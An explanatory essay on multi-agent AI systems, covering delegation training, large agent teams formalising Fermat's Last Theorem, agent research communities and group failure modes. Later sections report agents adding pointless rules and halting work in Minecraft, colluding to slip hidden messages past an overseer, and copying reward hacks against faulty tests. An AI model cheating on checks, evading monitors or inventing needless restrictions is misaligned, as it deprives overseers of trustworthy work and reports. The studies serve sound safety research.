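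OpenAI now trains its models in some environments with other agents. It gives them messaging tools and encourages them to achieve goals together. Brown called this very difficult to train. He attributes the improvement mainly to models becoming more general and powerful, and he hasn't explained what else the company changed.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI has published a fuller account. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on one of its models, explains how the company trained a lead agent to divide work among subagents, which it can start itself. According to Kimi's product page, the lead agent can manage up to 100 subagents without anyone defining their roles in advance.

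Moonshot trained the lead agent with reinforcement learning but kept the subagents' weights fixed. If all the agents learned at once, it would be hard to know which ones to reward, since a team can reach the right answer even when some members have made mistakes. The company began with small models as subagents, which are cheaper to run, and later replaced them with larger ones.

A leader that gets rewarded only for correct answers may never learn to delegate. At first it delegates badly, so doing everything itself gives better results, and it stops trying anything else. Moonshot calls this serial collapse. Its solution was to add two temporary rewards:

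reward = *a* × (reward for starting subagents) + *b* × (share of subagents' tasks finished) + (quality of the result)

The first term encourages the leader to try delegating. On its own, it would also encourage the leader to start many subagents with nothing useful to do, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The second term discourages this by rewarding tasks that subagents finish. Moonshot gradually reduced *a* and *b* to zero during training, so that by the end only the quality of the result affected the reward.

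Moonshot also limited how long a job could take. It counted what it calls critical steps, which are the leader's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each round:

critical steps = sum over rounds of (leader's steps + most steps taken by any one subagent)

Suppose the leader takes one step to start three subagents, which then take 10, 4 and 4 steps. The total is 19 steps, but only 11 are critical. If the leader divides the same work evenly, each subagent takes 6 steps and the critical steps fall to 7. The leader therefore learns to split work into parts of similar length. But this measure doesn't count wasted compute, because ten more subagents taking 6 steps each would leave the critical steps at 7.

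The training tasks were too long for one agent to finish within its limits. Some required searching many sources, and others involved long documents or many downloads. The prompts never included instructions to use subagents, but the leader used more of them as training went on.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 alone | With subagents |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (hard web research) | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
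| Moonshot's own test of large jobs | 41.6% | 58.3% |

On WideSearch, the team also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than the single agent. These are large gains, but Moonshot designed its own test to reward dividing up work, and limiting critical steps is closer to giving both sides equal time than equal compute. The method trains only the leader. The subagents report to it and don't learn to work with each other, whereas OpenAI's agents exchanged ideas within their groups.

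### Organisation without a designer

Ethan Mollick, who teaches management at the Wharton School, writes in his newsletter One Useful Thing that he was wrong to expect people to spend years working out how to organise agents, much as they would build a company. OpenAI set up the Navier–Stokes groups, changed their direction once and passed the best ideas between them, but no manager had to decide which of the 2.7 million messages mattered. Mollick sees this as another case of Sutton's bitter lesson, in which general learning replaces hand-written rules.

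Mollick argues that agents need less management because they lack many human problems, such as competing for promotions, protecting their own departments and keeping information to themselves. He is less sure how well they can organise the long, dull work that takes up most of an organisation's time.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives him partial support. Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build an online fantasy game in 12 hours. Some teams could organise themselves, some had instructions about which roles to create, and some had an agent as chief executive. The instructions made little difference, but the choice of model mattered a lot.

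As teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 agents grew, the share of their changes that made it into the shared program fell steeply. In one set of runs, teams of 80 agents proposed 876 changes with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but never finished most of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents completed most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents combined their changes while also working on files that other agents had written.

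This fits Mollick's view that better models matter more than how agents are organised. However, every team produced a bad game, with a confusing interface and a pace that people couldn't follow. Better coordination didn't help much when the agents had poor judgement about what makes a game enjoyable. Mathematicians have an advantage here, because Lean can check whether the parts of a proof are right.

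### What larger teams add

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 compare team sizes more directly. Smaller teams needed more than two hours to catch up with 100 agents. According to Understanding AI, the biggest gain came from going from one agent to ten, and larger teams added much less.

Whether the smaller teams cost less depends on how long they took to catch up. Ten agents working for 20 hours use as many agent-hours as 100 agents working for two. If the ten caught up in less than 20 hours, they cost less and did nearly as well. Someone who needs an answer the same day may still prefer the larger team.

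Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* leaves open whether teams can also produce conceptual breakthroughs. The Opus 5.5 results don't settle this, because a team that does no better on one set of tasks might still find a rare idea on another. The Navier–Stokes run may have produced such an idea, but OpenAI can't say whether a team of ten would have found it too.

Adding agents helps most obviously when the task is a long list of separate questions. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease* describes a study in which OpenAI worked with PerturbAI and Scripps Research on data from millions of mouse brain cells. The data recorded the effects of disrupting different genes. Thousands of agents running GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology, each took one genetic change, looked at its effects and searched the scientific literature for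 an explanation.

They finished in 32 minutes. The researchers estimated that people working through the changes one at a time would need months or up to a year. One lead came from DCTN1, a gene linked to a rare disease with symptoms like those of Parkinson's. Disrupting it increased the activity of genes that produce cholesterol, and the agents connected this with earlier work on how cells transport cholesterol. Scientists still have to test these leads.

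OpenAI compared the team with a single agent that received the whole workload. The single agent cited 11 scientific references, while the team cited more than 700. Experts who didn't know which system had written the reports preferred the team's 75 percent of the time.

The comparison shows that one agent shouldn't try to cover thousands of genes in one report. It doesn't show that the agents benefited from working together, because each had its own gene. A single agent could have covered the genes one at a time, starting with a fresh context for each, and its reports might have been just as good. At the full 32 minutes per gene, every thousand genes would have taken it about 22 days, so the team's main advantage may again have been speed.

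Cooperation can still change what a team finds. Anthropic also had 45 agents running Mythos Preview look for security flaws in 15 open-source programs, using a shared forum and reviewing each other's work. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

The cooperating agents used about a third as many tokens per flaw as the independent agents, but roughly half of the flaws they found were outside the main parts of the programs, where the independent agents had been told to look. When Anthropic counted only flaws in the main parts, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods. The cooperating agents built tools, specialised in particular kinds of flaw and chose where to search, so using both methods found more flaws than using either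 alone.

### Two formal proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) announced the first complete version that a computer can check. Two months later, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) described how a much larger team had produced another.

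| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Model | Research model similar to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Tokens written | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Length of proof | 13 million lines | About 1.9 million lines |
| Coordination | Prove2Me, with some human guidance | A leader agent and a shared database |

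In early attempts at the first run, agents lost track of what the others had done and stopped working together well. Anthropic solved this with Prove2Me, a platform that researchers at Columbia University helped design. It keeps a map of the statements that agents still have to prove and the smaller statements each one depends on. Agents can use the map to find statements that are ready to work on. Each proof has its own file, so agents don't interfere with each other's work.

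For the second run, Anthropic removed Prove2Me and the human guidance. It gave the agents 60 statements to prove, including the theorem, along with the necessary definitions, a one-sentence outline and 47 smaller results from the first proof. One agent led the other 999. Each had its own virtual machine, because a shared machine kept running out of memory or other resources at around 100 agents.

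The Russian technology site iXBT describes the team's organisation in *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026). In the first ten minutes, the leader created five database tables for assigning work, sharing plans and notes, and recording subtasks and finished proofs. It then put 16 or 17 agents on each statement.

After 27 minutes, the team had proved three statements. The leader postponed 47 statements that the agents considered too hard for the time available and moved almost everyone to the other ten, which took about 70 minutes. When the team returned to the harder statements, agents increasingly created their own subtasks and chose what to do next without waiting for the leader.

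The hardest part was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which Wiles's proof depends on. One agent had estimated the chance of finishing it at less than 1 percent. Once most other statements were done, the leader assigned about 750 agents to it. They broke it into 2,418 subtasks, nested up to ten levels deep, and proved it after 28.4 hours. Lean accepted the complete proof 18 minutes later.

The large team was useful even on a single difficult theorem, because agents could work on many of its parts at once. But 2,418 subtasks for 750 agents is only about three each, and some had to wait for others. Adding another thousand agents might therefore have saved much less time than the first thousand did.

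The second run was about nine times faster than the first, but the number of agents doesn't explain the whole speedup. The model was newer, and the team began with results from the earlier proof. The first run also used earlier work, with about 7 percent of its proof coming from previous attempts, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*.

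The token counts give a rough idea of how much the extra agents could have contributed. The first team wrote about 23 million tokens an hour, and the second wrote about 70 million. This threefold increase accounts for about half of the speed-up on a log scale, and the other half came from needing only a third as many tokens to finish. Extra agents can easily explain the faster rate, but they would normally need more tokens in total, because they have to coordinate and may repeat each other's work. The saving in tokens more likely came from the better model and the reused results.

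By this estimate, the extra agents contributed about a factor of three, although the number of agents rose by much more than that. The estimate would be too high if the newer model wrote tokens faster, and too low if some of the saving came from the larger team finding shorter proofs by trying more approaches at once. To separate these effects, Anthropic would need to give the same version of Fable 5.2 the same 60 statements and 47 results, and vary only the size of the team.

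## Can groups of agents build up knowledge over time?

The second team to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem started with 47 results from the first team's proof, much as mathematicians build on published theorems. Anthropic chose those results and passed them on only once, whereas human cultures have passed on knowledge thousands of times, mostly without anyone directing it. If agents could also pass on knowledge repeatedly without direction, a population of them might keep getting more capable between model releases.

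### A test for accumulation

A group of agents accumulates knowledge only if later agents do better because of what earlier agents left behind, so taking that work away should make them worse. They also have to do better than isolated agents given the same total effort, since a lone agent that keeps working usually improves too. A growing number of papers or tools doesn't show that either condition is met.

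Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, wrote the second condition as an inequality. In simplified notation:

R(generation G, after T steps of its own) > R(one lifetime of G × T steps)

R is the reward agents earn in environments they were not trained in. With five generations of 100 steps each, agents in the last generation have to beat a single agent that has learned for 500 steps.

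Cook and colleagues tested this with small networks trained by reinforcement learning, not language models. In one task, agents had to discover the order in which to visit goals on a 7 × 7 grid while seeing only the nine squares in front of them. The other tasks were to work out a hidden sequence of digits and to look for a short route between cities.

The first version of the experiment kept the weights fixed, so agents could learn only through their short-term internal state. Each new agent practised the task over several trials. It could see the best agent of the previous generation throughout the first trial, less often in later ones, and not at all in the last. In the second version, each generation began with random weights and learned through training. In both versions, agents that learned over successive generations outperformed agents that had the same total experience in a single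 lifetime.

If agents only copied what they saw, no generation could do better than the one before, so the researchers trained them beforehand with a demonstrator that made deliberate mistakes. This taught the agents to explore as well as imitate, which restores some of the variation that Henrich's theory requires and that exact copies of a model lack.

The experimenters also chose the best agent for the next generation to watch, but agents doing research would have to recognise good earlier work themselves. As in the tests of agent teams, a fair comparison should also include the best of many isolated agents.

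### How agents pass on knowledge

Agents based on language models can pass on knowledge through shared files and code. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) describes how 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 worked for two weeks on a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a computer. They produced a 100,000-line compiler in nearly 2,000 sessions, or about 125 per instance, so almost every session began with code from earlier ones. Code is a good way to pass on knowledge because the next agent can use it without understanding every line.

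Messages are quicker but easier to lose, since an agent forgets them when they drop out of its context window. Agents can also keep notes for themselves or for others. *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* (2026) studied an extreme case in which agents remembered nothing between turns and shared a store whose contents gradually decayed. The agents divided up roles, found ways to manage the store, and kept a set of myths going by rewriting them.

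Finally, a developer can train a later model on what earlier agents produced. This is the slowest channel, but it changes the knowledge stored in the model before it receives any input.

Agents in simulated societies use several of these channels. In *Project Sid* (2024), agents in Minecraft took on specialised jobs, changed their collective rules and spread a religion. The agents in *TerraLingua* (2026) need food and have limited lifespans, but the artifacts they make outlast them. Cognizant, which published the work, reports that agents built on artifacts others had left, forming branching lineages. These lineages show that agents inherit earlier work, but a later version of an artifact can differ from the original without being better.

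### A society of AI scientists

The largest attempt at a research community of agents ran from 19 August to 12 November 2026 on alphaXiv, a website where researchers discuss preprints. Thirty-five laboratories took part with 936 agents, most of which carried out one study each, from reading the literature to publication. Times Higher Education reports that the agents published 936 studies and exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had created.

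People made some of the most important decisions. According to CafeF's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026), the laboratories chose the models, topics and spending limits, and the agents then chose their own hypotheses, experiments and analyses. Nobody has fully verified the laboratories' own reports of how much people intervened.

Two AI judges compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar human preprints, without knowing which were which. The Russian site iXBT gives their average marks out of ten in *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026):

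| Criterion | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Claims match the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The agents did much worse on another measure of originality. Only 20 percent of their papers introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 89 percent of the human papers, yet the gap in marks for novelty was only 0.4 points. Perhaps AI judges rarely give a competent-looking paper a low mark for novelty, in which case the marks don't reflect most of the difference.

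The marks for rigour may be too high as well. The study found that agents overlooked errors in the code when they reviewed only the text of a paper. In the final week, one laboratory started the *Journal of Agent Research*, with agents as authors, editors and reviewers. Its reviewers ran the code and caught flaws that reading had missed. CafeF reports that when agents' important criticisms were checked in this way, the main conclusion changed in 77 of 156 cases.

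Human reviewers have been harsher on other work by agents. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers reviewed two papers by agents on subjects they had written papers about themselves. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, complaining of badly motivated experiments and no novel contribution. Two papers are too few to say much about agents in general, but these reviewers knew the subjects in depth.

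Reviewers can also be too impressed by novelty. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes earlier tests in which a language model's research ideas seemed more novel than human researchers' ideas. That advantage disappeared once experts carried out the ideas.

The alphaXiv agents had some of the habits a group needs to accumulate reliable knowledge. They often retracted mistaken claims in public before publishing, and they reported negative findings as often as positive ones. They also tended to cite work from their own group, which suggests they were reading it.

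However, the study compared the agents with people, not with isolated agents, so it can't show that the later papers were better because of the earlier ones. To find out, the organisers could give the same models the same topics and budgets, but block access to the other agents' papers and chat rooms. They could also run the experiment for longer, since 12 weeks left little time for a series of studies to build on one another.

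The low share of new concepts doesn't rule out accumulation either. If the 20 percent figure holds for all 936 papers, the agents introduced something new in about 187 of them. A larger population of agents might make up for a low rate of new ideas by writing more papers, provided someone can find the good ones. In this experiment, people had to decide which results deserved attention.

### Rediscovering known results

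*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) comes closer to a controlled test. Its system, Station, lets agents choose research directions, publish papers in an internal archive and build on one another's findings. Each run had six agents, with models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The researchers gave the agents questions from three recent conference papers, without the papers' findings or internet access. One question was whether an AI trained to solve box-pushing puzzles forms plans internally. They divided each paper's main findings into 10 to 12 parts and counted how many the agents rediscovered.

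| Question | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Does a puzzle-solving AI form plans? | 75.8% | 6.1% |
| Do language models' outputs have a simple underlying structure? | 70.4% | 33.3% |
| How do recurrent networks represent time? | 41.9% | 6.7% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% |

Codex Multiagent-v2 is an OpenAI system in which a lead agent delegates work to subagents. It had the same total experiment time as Station, so Station's lead is impressive, but the archive may not be the cause. Station also mixed models from different companies. One agent supervised the others and made them stick to their chosen directions, and every 50 rounds the agents had to reconsider whether their work was worth continuing. Without the supervisor and these reviews, Station's score on the puzzle question fell from 75.8 to 57.9 percent. Most of its lead remained, and only a run without the archive could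 show how much of it came from shared papers.

Du and Chung found that the agents often missed findings that required sustained work on top of earlier discoveries. On the puzzle question, the agents found signs of the AI's plans inside its network but, unlike the original researchers, didn't go on to discover that it plans in both directions. If agents are weak at building on earlier discoveries, a larger archive will help them less.

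### SwarmWorld

An experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) separated talking from inheriting. In SwarmWorld, by Pal, Wang and Buehler, agents live on a grid of 72 × 54 squares that suffers droughts, pollution and storms. They gather materials such as chitin and seaweed, build devices, and write programs to control them. The Vietnamese news site Soha says that 200 agents started out as equals, with no assigned jobs, and describes four conditions:

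| Condition | Messages, notes, teaching and trade | Copying other agents' programs | Shared world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full culture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No communication | No | Yes | Yes |
| No explicit culture | No | No | Yes |
| Isolated search | No | No | No |

In the third condition, agents could notice only physical changes, such as a new machine or a shrinking supply of materials. In the fourth, each of 100 agents had its own world, and the researchers took the best result on each measure.

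To test whether the technology would last, the researchers removed every agent and exposed the machines to a series of disasters. The score depended on how well the machines kept working. The shared world without explicit culture averaged 0.0446, about 25 percent higher than the best isolated agents, at 0.0356.

That gain can't have come from messages or copied programs, because the agents had neither. Agents may have seen existing machines and built different ones to fill the gaps. Or a world with more builders may end up with more machines, which would be an accumulation of equipment rather than knowledge. The comparison may also favour the shared world, because if each agent could make the same number of decisions, 200 agents could make twice as many in total as 100.

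In Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026), when agents could copy programs, they did so and changed them. One agent built a chitin device that switched on at a humidity of 0.35. Another copied its program, raised the threshold to 0.50 and installed it in a new device to compare the two, without any messages between the agents. *SwarmWorld* reports that most reuse began when an agent looked at an existing machine, not in conversation.

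Adding the full set of cultural tools led to more collaboration, but whether it improved results depended on which outcome the researchers measured and over what period. Isolated agents also remained competitive at producing the single best device. The paper, quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes (2026), therefore describes only "a bounded form of swarm advantage", which applies when agents have to build and maintain many interdependent technologies. The isolated agents' performance fits Wang and colleagues' finding that separate attempts preserve the chance of one exceptional result.

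The agents also specialised. They started with the same abilities, but some began exploring widely while others stayed near the machines to build and repair them. They changed roles as needs changed. Copies of one model can therefore learn to divide labour through their different experiences. This partly answers the doubt about whether near-identical agents can specialise, although taking on a role is a weaker form of specialisation than training in a subject for years.

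### Fifty agents in Minecraft

Groups can also hold on to the wrong lessons. Researchers at Olam Labs and the start-up investor Y Combinator gave 50 GPT-6.1 Sol agents three hours to build a thriving civilisation in Minecraft. PlayGround.ru's *Ученые поручили 50 агентам ИИ построить цивилизацию в Minecraft* says they began well and had a leader called Ada and a supply of wood within 90 seconds. Zombies and skeletons killed 22 of them on the first night.

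Dying has only minor consequences in the game, but the agents became extremely cautious. On the third in-game day, Ada stopped all digging, building and long expeditions and ordered everyone into a lit shelter. After one agent ate bread meant for another, the group spent three minutes on an inquiry and decided that food should change hands only through labelled chests. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* reports that four agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" to put one piece of bone meal on one block of wheat.

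This anecdote covers one group, with no isolated agents for comparison, and another attempt might have gone better if the zombies had killed fewer agents. But it is a good example of rules outlasting their usefulness. The agents remembered the danger and kept adding procedures, and nobody checked whether these were worth the time.

### Does poor memory make shared knowledge more important?

Continual learning is the ability to keep learning from experience after training. Current agents are weak at it because their weights normally stay fixed while they work. According to the newsletter Pathways AI, the usual substitute is a large collection of text files, and software adds the relevant parts to the agent's context. If an agent leaves no record of a job, it can't use what it learned there on the next one.

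Shared memory is more important for agents than for people. A human expert who writes a manual still knows far more than it contains. An agent that starts a new session has only the notes from earlier sessions, so any other copy of the model can learn as much from them as the agent that wrote them. Sharing a lesson with a thousand agents therefore takes little more work than saving it for one.

Much expertise is tacit, meaning that people have it but can't put it into words. Pathways AI points out that even careful interviews with experts fail to bring most of it out. A group of agents may likewise lose some of what its members learn, if long experience of a task teaches them things that don't fit into a note.

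Agents also can't read everything they have written. If each of the 936 alphaXiv papers were 10,000 tokens long, the archive would have about 9.4 million tokens, more than nine times as many as fit in a one-million-token context window. A team can divide the archive among its members, but if one agent has read about a problem and another has read about its solution, someone still has to connect the two. Search tools help only when an agent has some idea of what to look for.

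Mistakes build up as well. If each study in a series of ten depends on the one before and has a 10 percent chance of an undetected error, the series has only about a 35 percent chance of being entirely correct. This is less of a problem for proofs written in Lean, which a computer can check. In work that is harder to check, agents can inherit errors and bad habits, including cheating, along with useful knowledge.

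Updating the weights could remove some of these limits. Pathways AI describes hypothetical agents that learn during the day and have their weights updated at night. Developers could let copies of a model learn from different jobs, average their weights, and repeat the process with the merged copies. The copies would differ between merges, which would give the group more variety, and merging could spread skills that none of them had written down. But new training can make a model forget older skills, and developers don't yet have a reliable way to reward good work in areas where it is hard to check.

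Agents currently need external memory because they lack continual learning, but their limited ability to read and judge that memory restricts how much they gain from it. Better continual learning would ease this limitation, and shared records would still be useful, just as people who can learn on the job still need libraries.

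## What can go wrong when many agents interact?

If developers test only one agent at a time, they may miss the errors and bad habits that agents pick up from each other. In a group, what an agent reads depends on what the others have just done, so the same model with the same instructions may behave differently than it would alone. For example, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) describes earlier work in which groups of three models made more utilitarian moral judgements than single models did.

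### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides failures in groups of agents into three classes, depending on whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents have the same goal but choose actions that don't fit together. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Together, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Each model had learned a good rule, so testing either one only under the rules it had learned might not have revealed the problem.

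Conflict happens when agents with different goals end up with a result that could have been better for some of them without being worse for the others. This definition includes overfishing as well as war. In GovSim, a test in which language models share a fishery, a pasture or the right to pollute, the best of 15 models kept the resource from collapsing only 54 percent of the time.

Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, such as sellers keeping prices high together. Many German petrol stations began using pricing algorithms in 2017. Adopting them raised profit margins by 28 percent in areas with two competing stations, which strongly suggests that the algorithms learned not to undercut each other. Collusion could also undermine safety methods in which one AI system checks another. In one experiment, GPT-4 got a hidden message past an equally capable overseer 26 percent of the time.

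Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as models get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because a more capable agent may also be better at pursuing its own interests. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) raises the same concern about agents that compete for scarce resources, such as charging slots.

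These classes depend on the agents' goals, but a group can also go wrong because of how a choice, a belief or a habit spreads through it. Researchers have studied this mostly with copies of one model given the same instructions.

### Following the majority

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; final version in *Science Advances*, 2026) tests whether agents tend to agree when they have no reason to. The agents start out evenly divided between two meaningless options, "k" and "z". In each round, the program picks one agent at random, shows it every other agent's current choice and has it choose again. Agents don't remember earlier rounds, and the prompt doesn't include an instruction to agree.

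Let *m* be the number of agents choosing k minus the number choosing z, divided by the size of the group. The chance that the next agent chooses k is then roughly

P = ½[1 + tanh(β*m*)]

The function tanh rises in an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. The researchers call β the majority force. When β is zero, agents choose at random, and when it is large, they almost always join the majority. The formula fitted every model the researchers tested except GPT-3.5 Turbo.

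Suppose 60 percent of agents have chosen *k*, so *m* is 0.2. If β is 0.5, the next agent chooses *k* with 55 percent probability, and the lead tends to shrink. If β is 2, the probability is 69 percent, and the lead tends to grow. The threshold between the two outcomes is β = 1.

Physicists use the same formula in a simple model of a magnet. Each atom tends to point the same way as the others, while heat knocks atoms out of line. A high β corresponds to a low temperature, at which the atoms line up. Because the formula is the same, De Marzo and colleagues could use existing results about magnets to predict when a group would agree.

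Full agreement is harder in a large group. Even when nearly everyone has chosen k, each agent still has a probability of about e^(−2β) of choosing z. A group of N agents therefore has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time, and it reaches full agreement easily only if this number is below about one. That requires

β > ½ ln N

For a group to agree, the majority force has to be at least 1.7 with 30 agents, 2.2 with 80 and 3.5 with 1,000. For most models, the measured force also weakens as the group grows, so at some size it falls below this minimum. This happened at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, about 80 for GPT-4o and about 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents could still agree at 1,000, the largest size tested.

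De Marzo and colleagues compare these limits with Dunbar's number, the 150 to 300 people humans are thought able to maintain stable relationships with. I don't think this comparison means much, since agreeing on a letter is far easier than maintaining a friendship. The test for agreement is also very strict. With a β of 3, a group of 1,000 would usually have only two or three dissenters but would still count as failing to agree.

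As ScienceAlert points out, the experiment leaves out correct answers, memory, rewards, differences in what agents know, and practical consequences. Following the majority is sensible when the options are equally good, as with choosing which side of the road to drive on, but it becomes a problem when the majority is wrong.

In a follow-up, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave groups of 50 agents 100 pairs of real opinions. They added a term *h* to the formula for the model's own preference:

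P = ½[1 + tanh(β(*m* + *h*))]

If β is large and *h* is small, a group can get stuck on an opinion it would not have chosen if its agents had started evenly split. Agents running Gemma 3 27B normally preferred to classify people by gender self-identification rather than biological sex. But when 90 percent of a group started out preferring biological sex, nearly every group kept that preference. By contrast, groups always came to prefer renewable energy to fossil fuels, whatever opinions they started with.

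A group can keep a new opinion even after the agents that caused the change are gone. In one run, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that never changed their opinion to a group of 50, then removed them, and the original 50 kept the new opinion. They warn that small numbers of manipulative agents could have this effect, but the added agents in that run made up 41 percent of the enlarged group. "Misalignment" here means only that a group has departed from its usual preference, which need not be harmful.

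### The Flag Game

Majority-following matters more when there is a right answer and each agent has only part of the evidence. In *Flag Game*, a study from Harvard and NTT Research, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) gave each agent a small piece of a hidden flag and asked it to name the country. In the main version, agents running GPT-4o talked in pairs, sharing their guesses and sometimes their reasons.

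Groups of 16 were the most accurate. Smaller groups more often agreed on the wrong country, while larger ones more often split into two camps. In one run the flag was France's, but a piece showing only red and white could also have come from Peru's. Four agents didn't have enough evidence, 16 agreed on France, and 64 split between France and Peru.

Pavlova and Tanaka explain the split by the chance that somebody gets a decisive piece. Agents with a piece that seems to settle the question rarely change their minds, while the others copy what they hear. Suppose 20 percent of pieces point clearly to the right country and 5 percent point clearly to a wrong one:

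| Agents | Chance that someone has clear evidence for the right country | Chance that someone has clear evidence for the wrong country |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59% | 19% |
| 16 | 97% | 56% |
| 64 | Almost 100% | 96% |

A small group may have nobody who can correct a false guess, while a large one almost always has stubborn agents on both sides who keep persuading the undecided. This difference explains why wrong agreement gives way to division as groups grow, but not why accuracy falls. To explain the fall in accuracy, Pavlova and Tanaka also had to assume that undecided agents accept one answer more readily than the other.

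The best group size depends on the model, the flags and how the agents communicate, so it is unlikely to be 16 in general. The larger groups also had more evidence in total, so 64 agents should do at least as well as 16 if they could put their pieces together instead of only describing them.

Larger groups were also harder to correct. When the researchers gave one agent in eight a very informative piece, average accuracy rose by about 40 percentage points in groups of 8 but only about 17 points in groups of 128. However, Pavlova and Tanaka argue that a split can be less dangerous than agreement on a falsehood, because some agents still hold the right answer. Anyone relying on the group can also see from a split that something may be wrong.

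### How cheating spreads

Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether agents learn it from each other. Vaid fixed the plan and predictions for each experiment in advance.

The agents were given programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions banned writing code to fit a particular test and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task. An automatic check accepted any code that passed the visible tests, including cheats. In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, which usually showed whether each submission had been accepted.

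Only 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 94 percent of those who saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. But part of the difference between working alone and in a team came from one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. A later experiment gives a fairer estimate, because it varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record:

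| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Rejecting a cheat often failed to stop other agents from cheating. A note saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

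Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives agents permission to cheat and shows them how. Both effects probably matter. Labelling identical code as accepted rather than rejected made a large difference, which suggests that permission matters. But many agents also copied rejected cheats, perhaps because no honest solution could pass the test and the cheat showed them a way to pass. If so, hiding rejected cheats from other agents might prevent more cheating than marking them as rejected, though nobody has tested this.

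Warnings from honest agents worked best before a cheat had been accepted. With the same warning in the team chat, the share of agents that cheated was 20 percent when the record showed a cheat without a label and 82 percent when the record marked the cheat as accepted.

The habit of cheating also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, although the new record was empty. Only 32 percent did so if their first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference mostly disappeared (39 percent against 32), so the loss of detail in written notes was useful in this case.

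Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One agent in each network always cheated, and 64 always submitted honest code. Among the rest, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one. When the honest agents gave no warnings, the share who cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds.

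The planted cheater can't have caused all of this cheating. Eleven percent of the 191 free agents in a network is about 21 agents, but only six could see the planted cheat, so others must have started on their own. Cheating also depended heavily on the problem, since all 3,055 agents given a different one followed the rules.

About 80 percent of the agents in the study ran a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid cites another study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A model that resists cheating in one setting may therefore not resist it in another. Cheating may spread less in ordinary work, where agents can usually succeed honestly.

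### More effective but less ethical

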